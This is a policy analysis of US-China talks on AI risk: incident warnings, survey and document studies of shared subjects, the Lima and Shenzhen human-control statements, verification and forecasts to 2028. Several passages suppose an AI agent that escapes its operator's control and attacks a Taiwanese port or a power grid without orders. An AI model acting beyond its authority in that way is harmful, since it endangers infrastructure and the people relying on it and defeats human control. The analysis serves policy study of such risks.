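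Taiwan has no place on a US-China line, although it is the main victim and may have the best evidence. Beijing would not accept Taipei as a participant. Washington could pass technical details between Taipei and Beijing, but it would hesitate to give China information about a Taiwanese port's defences while China was rehearsing a blockade. Taipei might not believe a Chinese explanation that reached it through Washington.

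At **5 p.m.**, Beijing finally writes that Xiamen was hit too. The channel has given Washington something to offer those who want to wait, but it could not stop Chinese ships from turning merchant vessels away during those 12 hours. Officers at sea would also need the military channels.

If the Chinese military had instead launched the agent to close Kaohsiung, Beijing could send Washington a similar warning, claiming that a private company had lost control of an agent and asking for patience. For the first few hours, Washington might be unable to tell this message from an honest one. A secure line would prove who sent it but not that it was true. Washington could deceive Beijing in the same way, or pretend to need help so that Chinese engineers would reveal how they protect their ports.

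Both governments could reduce this risk by treating every warning as a claim to check. American forces could keep defending the port's computers and watching the Chinese fleet while they tested Beijing's account. The sender could help by including details the other side could confirm for itself, such as when particular machines would go offline.

A government that expects to use the channel again has a reason to be truthful, because the other side would hardly believe its later warnings after catching it in a lie. This restraint is fairly strong during a military exercise that both sides expect to end. It would be much weaker if Beijing had already decided to attack Taiwan, because making the US hesitate for a few hours might then matter more to Beijing than having a reliable channel afterwards.

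## What the talks would have to achieve to matter

Cooperation on drug control shows how talks can lead to practical action. According to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden welcomed China's decision to put 55 dangerous synthetic drugs and precursor chemicals under legal control when the two met in Lima that November. He also welcomed arrests in the trade and the closure of online platforms that supplied it. China might not have taken these steps otherwise, and Washington could confirm some of them by checking China's legal list of controlled substances. The AI talks have produced nothing comparable so far.

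### A standard for judging results

The levels below run roughly from the easiest result to the hardest.

| Level | What would count | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated meetings | Delegations meet on a schedule, without a new decision by the presidents each time | One confirmed session and no schedule |
| Shared definitions | Officials on both sides would sort the same cases in the same way | No official definitions, though Track 2 experts have a glossary |
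| Exchanged test methods | Specialists explain how they test for a particular danger, well enough for the other side to repeat the test | Bessent expected an exchange, but neither government has confirmed one |
| Tested procedures | Duty staff in both capitals rehearse a warning and correct what goes wrong | An agreed incident channel, with no announced drill |
| Changed conduct | A developer tests, delays or restricts a model, or an armed force changes a rule, because of the talks | No known case |
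| Checkable commitments | Each government can find out for itself whether the other has kept a promise | None |

The governments don't have to take these steps in order. They could rehearse the incident channel before agreeing on what "loss of control" means, and the rehearsal would probably show them why they needed a definition. But meetings, definitions and test methods are useful mainly as preparation. The talks would start to matter in their own right once the governments had tested procedures, because a rehearsed warning could prevent a wrong response in a crisis even if no company had changed its practices.

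Checkable commitments come last because they depend least on goodwill. After a quarrel, a government could not rely on a change in the practices of the other country's developers if it had no way of seeing that change. Such a change might still reduce the danger more than a checkable promise about something trivial.

It will often be hard to tell whether the talks caused a change. Suppose eight of China's ten leading developers publish safety results next year, up from five. Pressure from Chinese regulators, foreign customers or a frightening accident could explain the increase just as well. Better evidence would be a detail that probably came from the talks, such as a Chinese laboratory adopting a test that American officials had described at a session a few months earlier.

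Some diplomats would object that regular contact is valuable even when it yields nothing, because officials who know each other handle the next crisis better. That is a fair reason to hold meetings, but only if the same people keep coming. The delegates who met in Geneva in 2024 never had a second round.

### Which subjects could get that far

Shortly before the September summit, Kimmel published a survey of 13 people on what the talks could achieve. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump and Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in Track 2 dialogues about it. The respondents rated twelve possible subjects from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that official talks could make meaningful progress on the subject, given the many ways US-China dialogues fail. Value meant the subject's importance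 for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials were much more pessimistic about achieving it. They rated only two subjects above 50 per cent for feasibility: nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already agreed a statement, and using new models to fix flaws in open source software, code that anyone may read and reuse. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every subject and considered the subjects more urgent.

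On feasibility and value combined, four subjects came out ahead:

- CBRN risks, meaning the risk that AI helps someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Kimmel's version adds explosives)
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Kimmel thinks CBRN risks, biosecurity and non-state actors belong together because specialists can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align.

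The combined ranking obscures the former officials' lower ratings for some subjects. If they put only nuclear risk and open source software above 50 per cent, they must have put CBRN risks, biosecurity and non-state actors at or below it. Those subjects ranked well overall because people thought them important, or because the Track 2 group was hopeful about them. Kimmel advises the governments to begin with the most tractable subjects, yet suggests a focus on CBRN risks, which the former officials, who have experience of negotiating, considered less tractable.

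Fixing open source software is not in the top four but still deserves more attention. Banks and hospitals in both countries run much of the same open source code. If someone using an American model found a flaw in it, they could privately tell the programmers who maintain the code, and the repair would protect Chinese users too. Kimmel notes that a statement of principles might help but that the work itself requires close cooperation. The difficulty is that intelligence agencies may prefer to keep a flaw secret and use it.

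Thirteen people is a very small sample, and Kimmel found them through professional contacts and, for the Track 2 group, referrals. The former officials may be pessimistic because their own talks went badly, while people who volunteer their time for Track 2 meetings presumably believe in dialogue. In a group of seven, changing one score from 4 to 2 lowers the average by almost 0.3 points. Kimmel writes that the two leading subjects only "eked out" their place above 50 per cent, so one different respondent might have changed the result. Kimmel also presumably calculated the percentage from the 1-to-5 ratings, in which case no respondent estimated the odds directly.

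The phrase "meaningful progress" is another weakness. Respondents who would accept a joint sentence as progress could score the same subject very differently from those who wanted a change in conduct. The former officials may have rated nuclear risk highly because they knew the two presidents could agree on a sentence about it.

Kimmel did not survey Chinese officials, though feasibility depends equally on both sides' willingness. The views that aisafetychina collected in May fill a little of the gap. Cai Cuihong's list of high-risk subjects includes cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control, critical infrastructure and red lines in nuclear command, but not chemical or biological weapons. Xiao Qian does mention biosecurity, as one of the fields in which AI could give non-state actors new means of attack. These are only a few scholars' opinions, but they suggest that Chinese participants might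 have ranked cyberattacks higher and CBRN risks lower.

### What the two countries' documents have in common

Kimmel took some of the twelve subjects from *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), for which Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues read 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in the original languages. The documents included government policies, company white papers and the technical reports that developers publish with their models. The team extracted 430 passages, sorted them by the risk or type of regulation discussed, and graded the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak.

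The two countries' documents overlapped most on subjects where neither country had much to lose. The overlap was strong on unreliable AI systems and users' lack of information about them. Documents from both countries also supported using AI to improve safety and consulting a range of interested parties. Agreement was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, model evaluations and adversarial testing, or red-teaming, and weak on privacy, legal liability and what developers should have to disclose.

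The paper's most useful finding for the dialogue is that the two countries tested for dangerous chemicals differently. A Chinese state-linked think tank treated hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI framed the question as how much a model would help someone build a weapon, beyond what they could already find on the internet.

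The same model could pass a Chinese safety test and fail an American one. Suppose it refuses every question that names a nerve agent but helps a user improve a chemical process when the user leaves out the agent's name. A test for forbidden content would record a refusal, while a test of practical help would record a serious problem. If the delegations exchanged results without first agreeing on what they were measuring, each could wrongly conclude that the other's laboratories were careless or that a dangerous model was safe.

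Siddiqui and colleagues recommend dividing the work. Governments would discuss tests for abilities that affect national security, and how to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. Standards bodies would handle the reliability of commercial products, and industry groups the labelling of AI-generated content. Track 2 meetings would discuss newer ideas, such as registering models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. This would keep the official agenda short and leave the easier subjects to people who could keep working on them if the official talks were suspended.

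The study measures agreement on paper, and its data are old because the researchers collected the documents in April 2024. Much of the American evidence came from Biden's executive order, which Trump has since revoked. Two researchers graded each overlap independently and settled disagreements by discussion, but the team did not formally measure how consistently it had sorted the passages. The researchers also warn that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable. Since April 2024, China's AI governance framework has given more space to misuse and loss of control, so the overlap on dangerous capabilities has probably grown on the Chinese side. It is harder to say which American documents would now replace Biden's order.

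### The Lima understanding on nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (The White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The presidents also said their countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" manner.

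The two governments' accounts match closely. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) includes the sentence on nuclear weapons but leaves out the one on military AI. A ministry spokesperson's longer account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), included both a few hours later. The American readout and the spokesperson's account both present the statement as building on the "candid and constructive" dialogue on AI. This is polite diplomatic language, but it gives some support to the view that the Geneva talks contributed to the statement.

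Neither government defined "human control", and the understanding covers only the decision to use the weapons. An AI system analysing radar data could wrongly report incoming missiles and advise an immediate response, leaving the president eight minutes to decide. If the president gave the order, the country would still have kept to the understanding because a human made the decision, even though the danger came from the warning system, which the understanding doesn't mention.

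No outsider could easily check compliance either. Washington would have to see how launch orders pass through the Chinese command system, which would show it where to attack that system. Engineers could also change the software after inspectors approved it.

The promise is still fairly believable because few leaders would want to give up this decision, but for the same reason it probably changed little. The United States had already committed to human involvement in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The promise would restrain a government more if that government feared a surprise attack would kill its leaders, because it might then want to automate retaliation. By the standard above, Lima produced an agreed principle but no shared definition. Sun Chenghao's proposal to examine nuclear operations step by step would be the natural way to reach a shared one.

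### What "major military actions" covers

The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 is vaguer, starting with its wording. In a single interview, reported by AsiaOne, Bessent described it in three ways that would have quite different effects. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

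| Case | If humans must take part in "any military decisions" | If AI may not be autonomous for "major military actions" |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's defences automatically shoot down an incoming missile | Forbidden, unless switching the system on counts as taking part | Probably allowed |
| A drone picks a target inside an area that an officer has approved | Unclear, because the officer chose the area but not the target | Probably allowed for one drone, unclear for several hundred |
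| An AI agent shuts down a city's power grid without orders | Forbidden | Forbidden if a cyberattack counts as a military action |
| An officer approves a model's list of fifty targets in one minute | Allowed | Allowed |

Both navies already have ship defences that can fire automatically, because a person may be too slow to stop a fast missile. If Trump and Xi had meant "any military decisions" literally, they would have agreed to change how their warships defend themselves, which is very unlikely. The narrower wording, which covers only "major" decisions, is more plausible, but its effect depends on what "major" means. Bessent's remark about launching an operation is weaker still, since a human could approve the launch and leave every later decision to machines.

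China's account doesn't settle the question, because Xinhua reported only Xi's general appeal to keep AI under human control. Xi had already spoken of human control at the White House in September, The Business Times reported, and Wang Yi applied the same words to AI development in general in October, according to Xinhua. Their repetition in November is therefore poor evidence that Xi accepted something new about weapons.

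Bessent may have taken a general remark by Xi about human control as the agreement he was hoping for. The Straits Times reported that he had gone to Shenzhen expecting to discuss human command of AI. Or the presidents may have discussed weapons privately, and China may have chosen not to publish it. Beijing's main account of the 2024 Lima meeting left out the sentence on military AI, so an omission from one Chinese text proves little. But the fuller Chinese account of Lima followed within hours, and as of early December 2026 nothing similar has appeared about Shenzhen.

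Trump's version had less substance than Bessent's. He spoke of guardrails without defining them and said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation to hold AI back, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). These remarks are too vague for an armed force to turn into instructions for its officers.

For now, the Shenzhen understanding ranks below the Lima one because it rests on an American official's description of a conversation, while in Lima the two governments published nearly the same sentence. They could easily fix this by publishing one matching sentence after the Miami summit. They would make more progress if military lawyers from both sides worked through a dozen cases like those in the table and recorded where they disagreed.

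### When a promise depends on intent

A more precise text can fail too, as the 2015 agreement on cyber theft did. Each government agreed not to conduct or "knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". This left both free to spy for national security, which neither would have given up.

If an American aircraft engine maker found intruders copying its designs, Washington would have to show that they worked for the Chinese government, or that officials knew about them and helped. It would also have to show that the purpose was commercial, though the same design could help either a Chinese airliner manufacturer or the Chinese air force. Beijing could deny any involvement and ask for proof, and the best proof might come from secret sources that Washington would not reveal. The agreement named no third party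 to settle such a dispute.

Kimmel blames the agreement's failure on such disputes over intent and expects the same difficulty with frontier AI. The agreement may have had some effect, since the American security company FireEye reported in 2016 that successful intrusions by China-based groups had fallen. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement can at most have reinforced it.

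A promise not to steal AI models would have the same fault. Even if an American company could tell copying from testing and identify the rival responsible, Washington would still have to show that the Chinese government knew. The two governments would do better to work together against criminal hackers whom neither controls. Siddiqui and colleagues found that documents from both countries stress protecting a model's weights, and this cooperation would not require either government to admit anything.

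After the September summit, Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Like the earlier wording, this phrase would leave each side judging the other's purposes, since the two may have different culprits in mind.

Negotiators can avoid some of this by agreeing on actions each government will take. For instance, each could promise to have a machine on its territory disconnected within six hours of learning that an AI agent was using it to attack the other country. Nobody would have to establish who launched the agent or why, and the victim could see whether the attacks from that machine had stopped. The governments could still argue about whether a warning was accurate, but engineers can usually settle that with records from the machines.

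### What each side could check for itself

The proposals for a binding deal rely on each country sending inspectors to count chips in the other country's data centres, which neither government is close to allowing. Some smaller promises could be checked without inspectors. If the two sides agreed to answer every test message on the incident channel within ten minutes, each would have a complete record of the other's performance. If they agreed to report flaws in open source software, each could see the repairs that maintainers publish, but not the flaws that the other had kept to itself.

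Open models, which many Chinese developers release, offer a larger opportunity. If Beijing promised that its companies would build in safeguards against requests for help with biological weapons, American specialists could download the next model and test it without asking permission. The tests would show whether the developer had made an effort, but not that the model was safe, since a skilled user can often remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy.

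Chinese specialists would find it harder to check an equivalent American promise. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, so outsiders can use them only through the companies' own services and on their terms. A deal that let Americans test Chinese models but made China rely on American assurances about American models would violate the principle of reciprocity that Cai and other Chinese experts insist on. Washington could offer reports from independent evaluators, but Beijing would have to trust those evaluators.

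Military promises are the hardest to check, because a drone that waits for an officer's approval looks exactly like one that doesn't. The difference may be a single software setting. After an accident, a government could release records showing that an officer had approved the strike, but the other side would suspect they were forged.

A simple technique would help with part of that problem. Each day, an armed force could compute a short code from its sealed records and send only the code to the other side. The code would reveal nothing useful about the records, but it would no longer match them if anyone altered them later. After an accident, the government could open that day's file and prove that nobody had changed it since sending the code. An officer could still have entered a false approval at the time, and either government might refuse to open its file. But a government that had kept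 its promise would have a way to support its account, which neither the Lima nor the Shenzhen understanding provides.

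## What the projections to 2028 depend on

Nobody appears to have published a numerical forecast of whether the AI dialogue will still be running in 2028. Existing forecasts cover either AI agreements far more ambitious than the present talks or wider events such as an invasion of Taiwan. Applying them to the dialogue requires a judgement about how a clash at sea or a new tariff would affect meetings between Bessent and He Lifeng, and that judgement often matters more than the published number.

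### Forecasts about AI agreements

The closest thing to a forecast of the dialogue is a question on Manifold, a play-money betting site, about whether the two governments will jointly commit to a single technical benchmark or method of evaluating models by the end of 2027 (*US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark*, 2026). Manifold showed a 25 per cent chance, but apparently nobody had placed a bet, so this was only the starting figure. An automated system that turns research papers into forecasting questions wrote this one in April 2026. Its own estimate was 7 per cent.

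The system reasoned that the American government emphasises dominance in AI and that shared technical standards are much rarer than general communiqués. The rules are also strict, and the answer would be no even if Washington and Beijing agreed to accept the results of each other's separate tests. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected could therefore go very well without changing the outcome. The September agreement came after the estimate and should raise it a little, although only 13 of the original 21 months remain. Seven per cent seems reasonable for such a demanding result, but it is poor evidence of whether the talks will continue.

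In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a site that scores its users on accuracy, gave a 9 per cent chance that the US and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. Such a deal would be closer to Plan A than to the present dialogue.

Another Metaculus question is whether both countries will sign a treaty before 2030 that controls or monitors AI development. In January 2025, 19 forecasters put the chance at 35 per cent (*Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*). By July the figure was 19 per cent in what appears to be the same question under another title (*Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, 2024). The estimate for 2040 fell from 71 to 40 per cent. In between, Trump took office and started a trade war, which was a good reason to become more pessimistic. But with so few forecasters, a few new arrivals could also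 have moved the estimates that far.

### Forecasts about conflict

Forecasters have paid more attention to the risk of violence and have used different methods to estimate it. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) used professional forecasters from the top 2 per cent of Metaculus users, who started from a base rate (how often similar events had happened before) and adjusted it for recent news. In *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Hu, Kamel and Story (2025) held two workshops with experts and put the answers into a Bayesian network, a model of how much each event changes the odds of the next.

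Anyone can answer the Metaculus question on an invasion of Taiwan (casens, 2022). Struct tracks prices on Polymarket, where people bet real money.

| Event | Deadline | Chance | Date of forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China air or naval incident with military casualties | Before 2028 | 19% | September 2022 | Wehsener and colleagues |
| Chinese military action in contested territory, with at least five deaths | Before 2028 | 27% | September 2022 | Wehsener and colleagues |
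| China forces a rival off an outpost in the South China Sea | By 2030 | 15% | 2025 | Hu and colleagues |
| Large-scale military action across the Taiwan Strait | By 2030 | 11% | 2025 | Hu and colleagues |
| Full-scale invasion of Taiwan | Before 2028 | 12% | October 2025 | Metaculus |
| Full-scale blockade of Taiwan | Before 2030 | 40% | November 2025 | Metaculus |
| Invasion of Taiwan | By the end of 2027 | About 15% | June 2026 | Polymarket |

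The two 2030 estimates for Taiwan are hard to reconcile. A full-scale blockade would presumably count as large-scale military action, but the 90 Metaculus forecasters who answered the blockade question gave it nearly four times the probability that the experts gave to any large-scale military action. The forecasters may have had a milder blockade in mind. This disagreement matters more for the AI talks than the small differences over invasion, because a blockade could stop the talks for as long as it lasted.

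Wehsener and colleagues' estimate of 19 per cent covers a period that has mostly passed. If no qualifying incident has occurred since September 2022 and the risk has stayed constant, their estimate implies a chance of only about 4 per cent for the remaining 13 months. Using 19 per cent for 2027 would greatly overstate the danger.

These numbers all describe rare, violent events. An arms sale, a visit by a speaker of the House or a new chip rule is much more likely to interrupt the dialogue before 2029, but no published forecast covers how such events would affect it. The South China Sea also deserves more attention than it gets in debates about the talks. Hu and colleagues rate a Chinese seizure of an outpost there as more likely than a large operation against Taiwan, and a clash with the Philippines that killed 100 people as equally likely. The Philippines is an American treaty ally, so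 either event could end the scheduled meetings even if Taiwan were not involved.

Public forecasts also depend on what the public will find out. One forecaster in Wehsener and colleagues' study thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the United States would use a neural network in its nuclear command systems by 2028, but only a 35 per cent chance that this would become known. Together, these give about a 21 per cent chance that it would both happen and become known. Forecasts of the AI dialogue would face the same difficulty, since the round due in November may have taken place without an announcement.

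### Scenarios without numbers

Other analysts describe possible paths for the relationship without giving odds. Brookings sets out three for the rest of Trump's term: a soft landing, a hard split, and a period in which both countries buy time while reducing their dependence on each other. Brookings considers the third most likely because that path continues the current trend and suits both leaders.

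The AI talks could continue in either of the calmer scenarios, but they would probably achieve more in the soft landing. In that scenario, Brookings imagines the presidents agreeing that AI agents will never have authority to launch strategic attacks on the other country's critical infrastructure, which would be a real result. In the most likely scenario, the two sides are only buying time, and each has reason to keep meeting but little reason to reveal much. The talks would then be fairly likely to last but unlikely to produce much of substance.

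Brookings assumes that both leaders will restrain their officials. Amanda Hsiao of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, made the same assumption in May in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026). She expected relative stability for the rest of 2026, partly because Trump had held back new export controls and shows of support for Taiwan. Her prediction has held so far, even though Washington tightened the chip rules in November. That suggests stability did not depend on a complete freeze of export controls. Her assumption about Taiwan remains largely untested while the $14 billion arms package is on hold.

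Hsiao warned that the détente could turn volatile again "at a leader's whim" because the two leaders drive it. Taiyi Sun (2026), in *China–US Relations After Trump's Beijing Visit*, is more confident that economic dependence will restrain both sides, but he too thinks Trump's unpredictability can make summits a source of instability. A quarrel over a third country, such as Iran, could worsen relations even if the economic reasons for restraint stayed the same.

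### The calendar to November 2028

The trade truce expires first, on 10 January 2027. According to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), Bessent said in September that he had explored "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", but he did not commit to finishing one by January. BigGo Finance reported after the Shenzhen summit that the two sides had agreed to maintain the truce, but gave no new end date.

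China has suspended a further 24 per cent tariff on American goods for the duration of the truce and could impose it if the truce lapsed, according to Yicai Global's *[CIIE] China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026). It has also suspended export controls on 16 American entities, according to Ma Tong's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026).

A lack of news about the trade truce in the first days of January would not be alarming, because Beijing announced the last extension on 9 November, one day before the old deadline, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). Another short extension would give Bessent and He a new deadline in the spring, which would probably leave them less time for AI.

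When a new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, bills that the old one has not passed will lapse, including those on chips, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The risk of a new chip law will therefore be low at first but grow during the year. One likely candidate is the MATCH Act, a bipartisan proposal to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

Before the midterm elections, Brookings wrote that Trump's White House expected a Democratic House to try to impeach him. A president under that pressure might blame China for the country's troubles or want another friendly summit. Brookings notes that Trump has used his relationship with Xi as proof that he can make deals, which makes a sudden reversal awkward for him. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) nevertheless reports that analysts see the changing politics in Washington, the chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal as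 tests of the détente.

China's Communist Party holds its next five-yearly congress in the autumn of 2027. In the months before it, Xi would find it harder to overlook an American arms sale that made him look weak, but he would also have good reason to avoid a crisis he could not control. The congress could also change who leads the AI talks, and the first AI dialogue lapsed when its officials changed. He Lifeng will be 72, past the age at which senior officials have usually retired. If he left, Beijing would need someone else with the authority to deal with Bessent.

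Many pessimistic projections about Taiwan mention 2027. According to Improve the News, William Burns, a former CIA director, has said that Xi instructed the military to be ready by then for a successful invasion. Being ready doesn't mean having decided to invade, and Ben Lewis, quoted in the same collection, says longstanding American assessments find no fixed timetable for an operation.

Taiwan elects a president in January 2028. Hsiao expects tensions over the island to rise as that year's elections approach, and candidates, American visitors and the Chinese military could all contribute. The result might ease those tensions. ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, thinks the chance of an attack would fall if Lai Ching-te left office, because Beijing especially dislikes him. But the risk will not end on election day. The new term begins in May, and in May 2024 China began large military drills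 around the island three days after Lai's inauguration.

The American presidential election is on 7 November 2028. Trump cannot run again, and Brookings says Beijing already doubts that his successor would keep his approach. Chinese officials would have little reason to make a difficult promise on AI in the summer of 2028 if the next president might drop the dialogue in January 2029. They might prefer to continue the talks and save any concessions for the new administration. The talks could then still be going on at the end of 2028, having achieved almost nothing that year.

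### Why the shocks may come together

Estimating the risks from Taiwan and trade separately could understate the combined risk. Hu and colleagues treated military crises in different parts of Asia as separate to keep their model manageable, but they warn that several crises at once could carry much more risk than the sum of the individual ones.

Taiwan and trade affect each other. China could retaliate for a US arms sale to Taiwan by restricting rare earth exports, and if the trade truce collapsed first, Trump would have less reason to withhold the weapons. The same two leaders also discuss both subjects at the same summits. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026) notes that, hours before Xinhua reported that Xi had pressed Trump about Taiwan, the island's government had said it was not the focus of the Shenzhen talks.

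Economic dependence also links the risks of a trade war and a blockade, because it discourages both. If Bessent meets his 2027 target for reducing American reliance on Chinese rare earths, and China makes similar progress on chips, both could become more likely shortly before Taiwan votes.

Betting odds offer a little evidence that the trade and Taiwan disputes are connected. According to Benzinga's *Will China Attack Taiwan In 2026?* (2025), the odds on Polymarket of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan by June 2026 peaked at 24 per cent on 18 October 2025. That was eight days after Trump threatened China with an additional 100 per cent tariff. By 30 December, with the truce in place, the odds had fallen to 10 per cent, although China was holding live-fire drills near the island. The timing is consistent with traders seeing the two disputes as related. But the odds would have fallen anyway as the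 deadline approached, and nobody has shown what caused the peak.

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether Taiwan and trade shocks are linked. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a serious Taiwan shock in any year and a 20 per cent chance of a serious trade shock. If they are independent, both happen in 4 per cent of years and at least one in 36 per cent. Now suppose a Taiwan shock raises the chance of a trade shock in the same year to 60 per cent, while the overall chance of each stays at 20 per cent. Both then happen in 12 per cent of years and at least one in 28 per cent.

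The connection therefore makes quiet years more common and bad years worse. Such a bad year would be especially harmful to the AI talks, because the trade channel could no longer protect them.

### An illustration of talks that stop and resume

A small model with assumed inputs can illustrate how much a forecast depends on the question being asked. In the model, the talks are always either running or suspended. Running talks last 36 months on average before one side suspends them, and suspended talks take 15 months on average to resume. The model starts with the talks running and covers 24 months, roughly from now until the end of 2028.

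These inputs are plausible but far from certain. US-China talks have been broken off six times since 1999, or once every 55 months on average, and twice since August 2022, or once every 26 months. No single set of talks went through all of these breaks. Military and drug talks took fifteen months to resume after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

Let U be the average number of months that talks run before a suspension, D the average number of months a suspension lasts, and t the number of months covered. Then:

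- Chance of no interruption = e^(−t/U)
- Chance that talks are running at the end = U/(U + D) + D/(U + D) × e^(−t × (1/U + 1/D))

The first formula gives the chance that the talks run for 24 months without stopping. If the chance of stopping is about one in 36 each month, the result is e^(−24/36), or about 51 per cent. The second formula gives the chance that the talks are running after 24 months, even if they stopped and resumed along the way. Its first term, 36/51 or about 71 per cent, is the long-run share of time that the talks would be running. Its second term adds about 3 points because the talks are running at the start, which still slightly raises the chance two years later. The total is about 74 per cent.

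| Average time before a suspension | Average length of a suspension | No interruption in 24 months | Running after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 15 months | 51% | 74% |
| 18 months | 15 months | 26% | 57% |
| 36 months | 5 months | 51% | 88% |
| 36 months | 28 months | 51% | 66% |

Beijing suspended military exchanges for about five months after the 2008 arms sale. The gap between the Geneva and New York sessions is 28 months.

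With the first set of inputs, there is about an even chance that a quarrel will interrupt the talks before the end of 2028, and a 74 per cent chance that officials will be talking at the end of that year. In about 22 per cent of cases, the talks stop but have resumed by then. That share rises to about 31 per cent if suspensions come every 18 months. People who expect the same events could therefore still disagree about whether the dialogue is fragile.

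The model's biggest simplification is a constant risk of suspension. The risk would probably be higher around a Taiwanese election or the expiry of the truce. A suspension that began in January 2027 would have about a 78 per cent chance of ending by December 2028, compared with about 37 per cent for one that began in May 2028, when Taiwan's next presidential term starts. If most of the danger comes in 2028, the 74 per cent is too high. The chance of resumption isn't constant either, since past suspensions often ended when the presidents met.

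The model also makes the generous assumption that the talks are running now, though only one session has been confirmed. If they are idle, the chance that they will be running in 24 months falls from 74 to about 63 per cent. The model does not allow for talks that end permanently, or that lapse because nobody arranges another meeting. A lapse may last longer than a suspension, because neither government has publicly raised an issue that it can later declare settled.

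Averaged over the two years, talks would be running about 82 per cent of the time. The share would probably be lower during emergencies, because suspensions tend to begin in crises, when the two governments most need to exchange information.

The model also counts a meeting as a success even if it achieves nothing. Suppose, again only for illustration, that one in three running dialogues was useful. The chance of useful talks at the end of 2028 would then be about 25 per cent. Most people who think rivalry will defeat the dialogue are making a claim about that fraction, which cannot be estimated from the record of suspensions.
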